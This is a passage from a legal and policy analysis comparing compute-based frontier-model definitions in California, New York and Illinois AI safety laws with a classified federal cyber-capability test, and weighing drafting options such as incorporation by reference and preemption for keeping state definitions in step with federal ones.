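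New York is a useful comparison because its definition matches California's but some of its duties differ. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, and a harmonised approach to compliance is feasible.

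Cooley still lists several differences that developers must allow for. New York requires reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. In New York, large developers must also file an ownership statement, renew it at least every two years and pay a fee towards the regulator's costs. A company can meet both incident deadlines by following the shorter one, but it must still make the extra filing.

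These cases support the view that duties matter more than definitions. OpenAI wrote one framework for two definitions that differ by a factor of ten, but developers will have extra work in New York even though its definition is almost identical to California's. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* reports that Illinois based its law on California's and New York's but was the first state to require third-party audits.

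The evidence has important gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest developers, and their frameworks do not state how many hours of work they took. SB 53 is also much lighter than SB 1047. It mainly requires publication and reporting and has no equivalent to SB 1047's pre-training duties, so a company's compliance with it is weak evidence about a training run that crosses a revision date. Neither state has changed its threshold yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulator can make rules on how the law works, whereas California relies on recommendations to the legislature, so the two laws could still diverge.

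OpenAI continues to warn against inconsistent laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, argues that states should pass laws "that mirror one another" until there is a national standard (Lehane, 2026). He fears that a patchwork of laws would divert developers' resources from safety, especially at start-ups and small companies. He does not estimate how much would be diverted, and SB 53's revenue test already spares small companies its heavier duties.

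## Classifying a model when one government counts compute and the other tests capability

OpenAI could cover the European and Californian definitions with one framework partly because both start from training compute. Trump's executive order of June 2026, Order 14409, instead classifies models by their cyber capabilities, regardless of training compute. California and New York use a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and neither state could match the federal category by changing its threshold.

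### How a model becomes a covered frontier model

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order printed in the Federal Register, contains no figure for compute, cost or size. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, in which testers score different models on a standard set of tasks. The process measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that reaches a certain threshold is a covered frontier model.

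The Director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The order is a little unclear about what the Director determines. The sentence follows a phrase about setting the threshold, so it may not cover judging a particular model. Elsewhere the order provides only that developers can "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model qualifies.

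In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the order as giving the Director both jobs, and objects that no outsider could catch an error. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Government officials would still make the final decision, and the threshold would presumably stay secret.

Participation is voluntary, and a developer can ask about a model that is still under development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order ties the 30 days to this release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a window before public release. The order also bars the use of this section to create a mandatory licence. It creates no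 rights that a court could enforce, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge a designation.

The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A high score therefore marks a model as useful for defense as well as dangerous.

### A finished framework that the public cannot read

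In July, the Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and expected a definition by 1 August. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, added that the order does not specify which factors will decide the threshold or how much of the reasoning will become public.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

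The White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two senators were asking about the industry's influence on it. A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know. No report of its publication seems to have appeared by early December.

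If the benchmarks and thresholds stayed classified, readers would learn from publication how a developer submits a model but not which models are covered, which is less than the senators might hope for.

Executive Order 14434, a later order signed on 29 September, does not fill the gap either. It tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and calls for a proposed statutory definition of the new term by late November. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that only Congress can change the existing definition and that the order leaves earlier presidential actions unchanged. "Covered frontier model" therefore keeps whatever meaning the NSA has given it.

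### Four models under both tests

The table shows how the state definition and the federal test apply to four invented models. The state definition covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In these examples, every developer submits its model to the government.

| Model | Frontier model under state law? | Covered frontier model under the order? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, 4×10^25 operations, excellent at exploiting software flaws | No | Probably |
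| General-purpose, 3×10^26 operations, trained on little code and poor at hacking | Yes | Probably not |
| General-purpose, 3×10^26 operations, excellent at exploiting software flaws | Yes | Probably |
| An open-weight model of 3×10^26 operations that another company fine-tunes for hacking with 10^23 more | Probably, though the second company probably has no duties | Probably |

The word "probably" appears in the last column because the threshold is secret. If the NSA set it very high, even the models that are excellent at hacking might fall below it.

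No compute threshold would let California match the federal test, which would cover the smaller model that is good at hacking and leave out the larger one that is poor at it. A threshold below 4×10^25 would cover both models, one between 4×10^25 and 3×10^26 would cover only the larger model, and one above 3×10^26 would cover neither.

This problem differs from the gradual drift that SB 1047's yearly revisions were meant to handle. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given level of cyber skill falls by two-thirds each year. A level that takes 10^26 operations this year would take about 3.3×10^25 next year and 1.1×10^25 the year after. If every model improved at that rate, an agency could keep the two definitions aligned by lowering the threshold on the same schedule. But models trained with the same amount of compute differ in cyber skill, because their developers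 choose different data and train them for different work. Even a threshold that follows the average will therefore misclassify some models.

SB 1047's abandoned "similar capability" wording would have been closer to the federal approach because it was based on performance. However, it relied on common benchmarks of general ability, and a model can score well on those without being good at hacking.

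The two definitions also diverge on specialised models. The order refers simply to "AI models", so a system built only to attack networks could be a covered frontier model. Under SB 53, a frontier model must be a foundation model, and a single-purpose tool probably isn't one, whatever its size.

Unlike Order 14110, the order does not settle whether a model's safeguards affect its status. If the NSA tests models with their safeguards on, two versions of one model could have the same training compute, yet only the version without them would be covered.

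### What a developer can know in advance

A developer can calculate in advance whether a model will meet the state test. The 20,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would reach 10^26 operations after about 146 days, so a company that wanted to stay below California's threshold could plan to stop after 130 days and leave room for some reinforcement learning. The rules for counting compute are unclear in some cases, but a company knows months ahead whether its total will be close to the threshold.

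Under the federal test, the company would need to know how well its finished model will perform, which tasks the NSA will set and what score makes a model covered. It can roughly forecast performance from its earlier models and run its own cyber tests after training, but it cannot convert those results into a score on a classified benchmark or tell whether that score is high enough for the model to be covered.

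A developer can ask the government whether its model meets the threshold, as the order intends, but the answer will cover only that model, and the government has to share its assessments only "as appropriate". Learning that one model narrowly missed the threshold would help a developer judge its next one, though that information could go out of date without warning. The order calls on the agencies to "develop and maintain" the process, which suggests that they will revise it. The NSA can apparently change its benchmark without telling anyone, whereas Commerce had to publish its proposed rule under Order 14110 in the Federal Register.

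Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies have read the framework while open-source developers largely have not. Advance knowledge matters more to open-source developers, because they cannot take back a model's published weights if they later learn that the government considers the model dangerous.

There is still a reasonable case for secrecy. If the NSA published its tasks, developers could train on them, deliberately or not, and a high score would no longer mean much. The tasks might also reveal which weaknesses the agency knows about. The order does not give its reasons for secrecy, but these risks make a capability test for hacking harder to publish than a compute threshold.

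Outside researchers cannot measure how far the state and federal definitions overlap. They would need each model's training compute and benchmark score, plus the federal threshold. They have rough compute estimates for some models, but no scores and no list of designated models. They also do not know which companies have joined the scheme. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, notes that the NSA's deputy director did not name them. A model may be missing from the category because it scored too low or because its developer never submitted it.

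In June, OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers at the administration's request, as the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports. The agencies had not finished the framework by then, so the request is weak evidence of how they would classify Sol under it. OpenAI described Sol as better at finding and fixing software flaws than at attacking, and as below the company's own risk threshold, but the request does not establish that the federal threshold is lower than OpenAI's.

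### Compute as a stand-in for danger

The choice between compute and capability was already in dispute when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about AI. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

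His point about smaller models applies to any compute threshold. The federal test addresses it only for cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, although such weapons were a central concern of both SB 1047 and Order 14110. Neither a compute threshold nor a cyber test addresses his complaint about the setting in which people use the model.

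In 2024, Heim and Koessler made the most careful argument for using compute. They argued that it correlates with capability and is easy to work out, even before training, though they did not claim that it measures danger well. They therefore recommended it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but thought regulators should not rely on it to decide which safety measures a developer must take.

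Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Cohere, doubted that the filter would work for long. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Better data and training methods were helping newer small models outperform much larger old ones. Developers could also improve a finished model by letting it do more computation when it is used, which adds nothing to its training compute.

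Computation at the time of use can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a task. Suppose a model finds a way into a certain system in 5 per cent of attempts. A user who runs it 50 times has about a 92 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50), if the attempts are independent and the user can tell when one has worked. The repeated runs don't add to the model's training compute, so its status under state law stays the same, but its score on a cyber benchmark could vary a great deal with the number of attempts the testers allow and the tools they provide.

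The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that training thresholds could become less effective if developers make progress mainly by using more compute each time someone uses a model. The effect is less clear if they use the extra compute during training, for example on reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for reinforcement learning but does not address extra computation by users.

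Later models have given Hooker's position some support. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is newer and broadly more capable. One estimate about two models from one company is enough to show that a newer model can do more with less compute. It does not show that compute has stopped mattering, since both training runs were still very large by 2024 standards.

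A weakness of capability tests is that experts can disagree about what the results mean. In June, the Trump administration acted against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their cyber capabilities. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and the company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to the Los Angeles Times. He may be wrong, but outsiders have no agreed standard for deciding. Disputes over compute are usually narrower, because different counting rules change the result only for a model near the threshold.

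The right test depends on the duties it triggers. Under SB 53, the developer of a large but harmless model has to do some paperwork, and compute is a good enough test for that purpose. SB 1047 would have imposed much more on the same evidence, and Newsom's criticism was stronger as an argument against that bill. To decide whether a finished model is too dangerous to release, a government needs to know what the model can do. But a capability test could not have triggered SB 1047's duties before training.

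### How far a voluntary category can fragment compliance

On paper, the federal category adds almost nothing to a developer's legal burden, because a company that stays out of the scheme has state duties but none under the federal order. The Congressional Research Service is concerned that the scheme will miss models it ought to examine if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are narrow.

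A company that does take part has to fit the government's access into its schedule. If it plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027, a full 30-day window would open on 30 January, and it would need to know the model's status before then. It could meet its state duties without disclosing a classified score, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety information but lets them redact material to protect national security.

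The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that this legal picture is misleading because the framework is "voluntary" in name only. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, which the administration cleared for a broad launch on 8 July. The think tank argues that companies now know what may happen to them if they decline a federal request. Conner wrote both this article and the one in Lawfare, so the two represent one author's view.

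The argument is persuasive about the pressure. OpenAI connected its limited release to the order, saying it was working with the administration on the framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. But neither case depended on the definition of a covered frontier model, which the agencies had not yet completed. The government restricted Anthropic's models under export-control law and asked OpenAI to limit its release. If the government can hold back a model without designating it, then even if the state and federal definitions matched perfectly, a developer could not use them to determine whether its launch was safe from interference.

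The federal side, then, mostly disrupts the release date. OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance, and Fable had been unavailable for two weeks when the Los Angeles Times reported on it. Delays like these could cost a large developer more than checking its models against two definitions. They would be just as long if California had adopted the federal category word for word.

Voluntary commitments can also take on legal significance over time. On the day he signed Order 14434, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a separate accord on internal controls and audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. Arnold & Porter warns that such commitments can come to shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. The order's framework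 could have the same effect. After a serious cyberattack, a developer that had never submitted its model might have to explain why in court, and it could not easily argue that the model was below a threshold it had never seen.

For smaller companies, the mismatch is more likely to leave a gap than to duplicate work. The developer of the 4×10^25-operation model in the table has no duties under SB 53, because the model was trained with too little compute. The federal test would probably identify the model as dangerous, but the order gives the NSA no power to make the developer submit it.

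## Writing a state definition that keeps step with a federal one

A state cannot copy a secret federal threshold, but it can decide in advance whether and how its own definition should change if Congress or a federal agency adopts a public one. A drafter has at least seven options, ranging from a number not tied to federal law to a federal statute that overrides the state's.

Suppose Congress enacts a threshold of 10^27 operations on 1 March 2028, effective that day, while California's is still 10^26. The table shows when the federal change could take effect in California under each option, and what would happen if Congress later repealed its definition.

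| Tie to federal law | Who controls a change | Earliest effect in California | After a federal repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | State legislature | 1 January 2029 | The state number stays |
| Duty to consider federal thresholds | State agency | Its next regulation, if it agrees | The agency's number stays |
| Duty to align, as in SB 53 | State legislature, on an agency's advice | 1 January 2029, or a year later if it waits for the advice | The state number stays |
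| Federal definition as of a set date | State legislature | 1 January 2029 | The copied version stays |
| Federal definition as later amended | Congress or a federal agency | 1 March 2028 | The state may have no definition |
| Federal compliance accepted | A state agency chooses the federal rule, and federal officials write it | When the state agency approves the rule | State duties return |
| Federal preemption | Congress | 1 March 2028 | State law normally revives |

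The dates fall in January because a California law passed in one year usually takes effect at the start of the next. The Legislature can act faster by passing an urgency statute, which needs a two-thirds vote.

### A number that only the Legislature can change

California's current law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Developers can rely on that fixed number until the Legislature passes another bill, even if the federal definition changes.

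The disadvantage is that the number goes out of date. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the expert report that preceded SB 53, the Institute for Law & AI warns that numerical thresholds are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete". In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Orrick expects more models to cross the threshold as computing improves, which could extend a law aimed at well-resourced companies to many others.

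An earlier draft of SB 53 contained a finding that the 10^26 threshold captured the current frontier and covered only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The enacted law sensibly omits this finding, which could have become false while the threshold stayed in force.

### SB 53's duty to align

SB 1047 would have required GovOps only to consider federal thresholds. SB 53 has stronger wording but gives the responsible agency less power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. As far as the law's purposes allow, its recommendations "shall align with a definition adopted in a federal law or regulation".

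The duty applies to the Department's advice. If Congress adopted 10^27, the Department might have to recommend the same number, but the Legislature could ignore the recommendation and keep 10^26. Under SB 1047, GovOps could have rejected the federal number or, with the board's approval, adopted it without a new bill.

Whether following a federal change would suit SB 53's purposes probably depends on the direction of the change. The law's definition of a frontier model is supposed to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and its findings include a concern about burdening smaller companies behind that frontier. Raising the threshold to 10^27 operations would fit those aims if the leading models were by then far larger, but lowering it to 10^25 would fit them badly because it would cover models well behind the leaders.

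SB 1047, by contrast, would have required GovOps to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, even if they were no longer the most advanced. California is therefore more likely to follow a federal increase in the threshold under SB 53 than under SB 1047. An opponent of the increase could still argue that models between the two thresholds remained dangerous. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, but suggests additional legislation for them.

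The duty also refers to a "definition", which includes more than a numerical threshold. If a federal law used 10^26 but counted only the main pre-training run, it would leave out some models that SB 53 covers. To align fully, the Department would also have to recommend the federal counting rule.

The Department must also consider how soon developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. All three favour a compute threshold over a test of finished models, but they carry less weight than federal alignment because the Department only has to consider them.

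In the first round of this process, the California Department of Technology invited comments on the three definitions through an online form by 1 June 2026 and reserved the right to publish responses with their authors' names. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a public tracker of agency reports, showed no report filed as of 7 August. If the first report recommends a change and the Legislature passes it in 2027, the new definition would ordinarily apply from January 2028.

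### How the Attorney General lost the power to update the definition

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes an earlier version of the bill that would have let the Attorney General redefine the "large developers" it regulated, by regulation, every year from 2027. The bill defined a large developer as anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. That definition would have applied until the first regulation, so a missed deadline would not have left a gap.

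Under the draft, the Attorney General could not have used this power to add poorly resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, to the definition, even if he found that they might create a substantial catastrophic risk. He would have had to send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. Within that limit he would have had considerable freedom, since the committee expected him to be able to use capabilities or financial resources as criteria, as well as compute.

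By September the bill no longer contained the rulemaking power. In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with a higher revenue threshold, a lower maximum penalty and the end of mandatory audits. The committee gave no separate reason for the removal and did not name an opponent who had asked for it.

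The opponents' letters do not establish the reason for the 2025 amendment. The Business Software Alliance's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter of 21 August from a software trade group, mentions that the Attorney General could update the definition but does not specifically object to that power. Its complaints concern audits, incident reports and the decision to regulate models instead of their uses. NetChoice's 2024 complaint about "regulatory whim" under SB 1047 is a plausible explanation for the amendment, but nothing directly connects the two.

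The July draft required the Attorney General to consider federal thresholds but not to align with them. The duty to align came later, and in SB 53 as enacted it applies to an agency that can only advise. This arrangement spares developers yearly changes by regulation but slows the state's response to federal changes. In the March 2028 example, the Attorney General could have adopted the federal number by January 2029 without a bill under the July draft. Under the enacted law, the Legislature would have to pass a bill by then, possibly before receiving the Department's advice.

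### Whether the classified federal test counts

Executive Order 14409's classified cyber test probably does not trigger the duty to align. SB 53 lets the Department consider thresholds in federal "law, guidance, or regulations", but the alignment duty covers only a "law or regulation". Both lists appear in the same paragraph, so the Legislature seems to have left guidance out of the duty on purpose.

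The order contains no threshold and leaves that to a classified process. Even if an executive order counts as federal law in a broad sense, it would be a stretch to call the result of that process a definition "adopted in" the order. A cyber test would also fit SB 53's purposes poorly, since the law also covers biological and chemical weapons and loss of control. Outsiders could not verify which models passed a secret test.

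The Department may still have to take the federal process into account as guidance. It could also recommend a public capability test of its own. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the Department may recommend criteria beyond compute and revenue. It quoted the state's expert working group, which wanted lawmakers to be able "to change the metrics altogether". If a federal agency later published its cyber threshold in a regulation, the argument for a duty to align would be much stronger.

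The 10^26 threshold in the export rule, which has been rescinded but not repealed, is a better match in form, provided that it is still in the published regulations when the Department reports. Aligning with the number would require no change, but aligning with the whole definition would mean exempting models weaker than the best open-weight one. That exemption would suit export policy better than a law on safety disclosures.

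### Copying the federal definition

A state can also adopt the federal definition by reference. If it adopts the version in force on a particular date, later federal changes don't change the state's definition until the legislature moves the date. California does this with much of its income tax. It generally used the federal tax code as of 1 January 2015 until a 2025 law moved the date to 1 January 2025. A ten-year-old compute threshold would predate every model discussed here.

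Adopting the federal definition "as amended from time to time" removes the delay. Lawyers call this dynamic incorporation, and it raises a constitutional problem because it lets another government write part of the state's law. In *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), the California Supreme Court said that a legislature may adopt another jurisdiction's existing rules, but that courts generally treat the adoption of future ones as an unlawful delegation of legislative power.

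The leading case on how to read such references is *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948). California's Alien Land Law restricted property rights for Japanese nationals, who could not then become American citizens, except where an existing treaty protected them. A 1911 treaty allowed them to lease property for trade. The United States ended the treaty in 1940, and a landlord argued that a company controlled by Japanese nationals had therefore lost the right to lease his theatre. The California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the state law had incorporated the treaty's terms as they stood when the law passed, so it still allowed such leases after the treaty ended.

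Under *Palermo*, a statute that refers to a specific provision of another government's law normally adopts it as it stood at the time, and the provision remains part of state law even if the other government repeals it. A reference to a general body of law normally includes later changes. In *In re Jovan B.* (1993), the same court treated legislative intent as decisive where the wording is unclear. If a California statute defined a frontier model by citing one section of a federal act, a court would probably apply the version in force when California passed its law, unless the statute indicated otherwise.

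Clear wording settles how a court should read the reference, but it does not remove the delegation problem, which later cases have made less severe. *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968) concerned a proposal to tie firefighters' pay in Alhambra to pay in Los Angeles. Future decisions in Los Angeles would have changed Alhambra's wages automatically, but the court upheld the proposal because Alhambra's voters would have made the basic policy choice themselves, and Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay, which protected Alhambra from arbitrary increases. In *Gerawan Farming v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board* (2017), the court confirmed that a legislature must resolve the fundamental policy issues and give adequate direction to whoever carries out the policy.

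A compute threshold could pass that test if the Legislature first decided to regulate the most advanced models because of catastrophic risk, and adopted federal numbers only for that purpose. The safeguard would be weaker than in *Kugler*, where Los Angeles and Alhambra both wanted to hire firefighters at a reasonable price. A federal agency might raise its threshold to reduce paperwork, as BIS hinted it would, and that reason has little to do with which models California should watch.

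California already uses dynamic incorporation elsewhere. Its food and drug law adopts federal food-labelling regulations, including later amendments, as state regulations. The California Supreme Court relied on that law in the *Farm Raised Salmon Cases* (2008), although it did not have to decide a delegation challenge. The older cases are therefore a reason to draft carefully, but they do not prove that the method is impossible.

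Legal scholars disagree about how worrying the practice is. Michael Dorf, in *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (2008), accepts that it can save effort and solve coordination problems, but objects that it gives away lawmaking power and that the harm to democracy grows as the decision becomes harder to reverse. Jim Rossi, in *Dynamic Incorporation of Federal Law* (2016), thinks state courts go too far when they rule it out in advance. Dorf's objection is weaker for a compute threshold, because California could replace the federal number by passing an ordinary statute. The practical danger is that nobody notices the need to do so until the federal number has changed.

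A federal repeal would cause more trouble than an amendment. If SB 1047 had adopted the federal threshold along with any later amendments, Trump's revocation of Order 14110 in January 2025 could have left the state law with no threshold. A court might have kept the last version to avoid that result, but the drafter can prevent the dispute by adding a sentence that keeps the last federal number in force after a repeal.

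### Accepting a federal report in place of a state one

For incident reports, SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. The federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require a report to California.

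A developer that wants to use this route must declare its intention to the Office. From then on, meeting the federal standard satisfies California's reporting duties. Failing to meet it violates the state law, so a large developer that missed a federal deadline could face a state penalty of up to a million dollars, on top of any federal one.

This arrangement can work even if the definitions do not match. Suppose a designated federal rule applied only above 10^27 operations. A developer that had trained a model with 3×10^26 would have no federal duty to report. But SB 53 also accepts "meeting the standards stated by" a designated document, which suggests that the developer could satisfy California's requirement by following the federal procedure voluntarily, provided a federal agency was willing to receive the report.

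The exemption covers only the section on incident reporting. The developer would still have to publish its safety framework and transparency reports, and a large developer would also have to send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nonetheless thought the provision might "lay the framework for a national standard for adverse event reporting".

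If a federal rule no longer meets the conditions, the Office must revoke the designation, and developers return to reporting under state law. If the federal rule is repealed, developers could briefly be relying on a rule that no longer exists, until the Office revokes the designation. The Office could avoid this by making each designation expire automatically on repeal.

### New York and Illinois

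New York and Illinois now use the same compute threshold as California, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, the same two conditions as SB 1047. The amendments replaced those conditions with California's definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also repeats parts of SB 53's findings, including the passage about collective safety depending on developers taking due care.

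Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 takes the same approach, with heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
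| Main state body | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who can change the threshold | Legislature, with yearly advice | Legislature | General Assembly, presumably |

IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that New York's office may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". The power to implement a statute does not normally include changing its numbers, so the office probably could not replace 10^26 with 10^27. It might be able to decide how developers count, for example whether the total includes synthetic data. A narrow counting rule in New York could exclude a model that California covers, even though both statutes use the same number.

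The three states' thresholds also match only because their laws copy the same number. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 in January 2028 on the Department's advice, the other two would stay at 10^26 until their own legislatures acted. California's law would then no longer cover the developer of a 3×10^26-operation model, but the other two states' laws still would. SB 53 requires the Department to consider federal and international thresholds but does not mention those of other states. Because no federal frontier-model statute exists, that omission may matter sooner than the alignment duty.

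The states could also reach different conclusions about the same federal reporting rule. A federal deadline of ten days for incident reports would be stricter than California's usual 15 days but much looser than New York's 72 hours. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls the 72-hour deadline a "marked departure" from California's law. Illinois's SB 315 also gives large developers 72 hours, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, which describes the bill as allowing "interoperability with certain federal regulations." That wording suggests a provision like California's, but the summary is too brief to show which duties a federal report would satisfy.

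### Federal preemption and the bills in Congress

The strictest way to keep a state definition in step with a federal one is to let federal law override it. Section 22609 of SB 1047 provided that the bill would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it, and SB 53 has the same rule. These clauses change little, because the US Constitution already makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law, but they make clear that the rest of the state law should survive if Congress displaces only part of it.

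California's SB 53 itself preempts any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Developers therefore do not have to compare the state's definition with one from a city such as San Francisco.

The president cannot do the same to the states by executive order alone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a Trump order directing agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and identifies the New York and California laws as likely targets. The White House has also published a policy framework calling for preemption of state laws on "AI development". To carry that out, the administration would need an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court victory.

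Preemption proposals in Congress have tended to cover a very broad range of state AI laws. The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 applied to state laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, whatever their size. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Representative Michael Baumgartner's American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, introduced that September, proposed a similar five-year ban. Under either text, California could not have saved SB 53 by changing its threshold, because the law would still have regulated AI models.

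Another approach is to define the models first, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would. Introduced the same month, the bill would create a federal testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its purpose is to evaluate dangerous systems rather than override state laws. If Congress enacted that definition, SB 53's alignment duty would apply, and the Department could recommend keeping California's threshold.

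The two approaches could combine badly. Suppose Congress regulated models above 10^27 operations and preempted state duties only for those models. California would lose its authority over the largest models but keep it over those between 10^26 and 10^27. Developers of these smaller models might then face three state laws while the leading companies faced one federal law. Congress could avoid that by preempting state duties for the smaller models too, but that would leave them with no safety rules of this kind.

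A preempted state law can take effect again when the preemption ends. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the US Supreme Court held that Louisiana's insolvency law came back into force when Congress repealed the federal bankruptcy act that had suspended it. If Congress preempted SB 53 and later repealed the federal law, SB 53 would probably come back into force too, with the threshold it had when it was preempted. That threshold could be badly out of date if the federal law had lasted many years.

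### A workable combination

A drafter who wants the state definition to follow the federal one closely, without giving up state control, could combine parts of several options. The statute would set its own compute threshold. If Congress or a federal agency published a different one for managing catastrophic risk, the Department of Technology would have 180 days either to adopt it by regulation or to explain publicly why it did not suit the law's purposes. The state's most recent threshold would stay in effect if the federal one were repealed, and each training run would remain subject to the threshold that applied when it began.

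In the March 2028 example, California could match the federal number by 28 August 2028, four months before an ordinary bill could take effect. The deadline leaves time for California's usual 45-day comment period and legal review. A secret test would not trigger the deadline, which applies only when a compute threshold is published. Delegation would also be less risky than under automatic adoption, because a state agency would review each federal change under a policy the Legislature had already chosen.

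This would restore some of the rulemaking power that the Legislature removed in 2025, and opponents might object again. But the Department could choose only between the existing number and the published federal one, so it would have far less discretion than the Attorney General would have had. A developer would know both possible outcomes as soon as the federal government acted and could plan its next training run around them.
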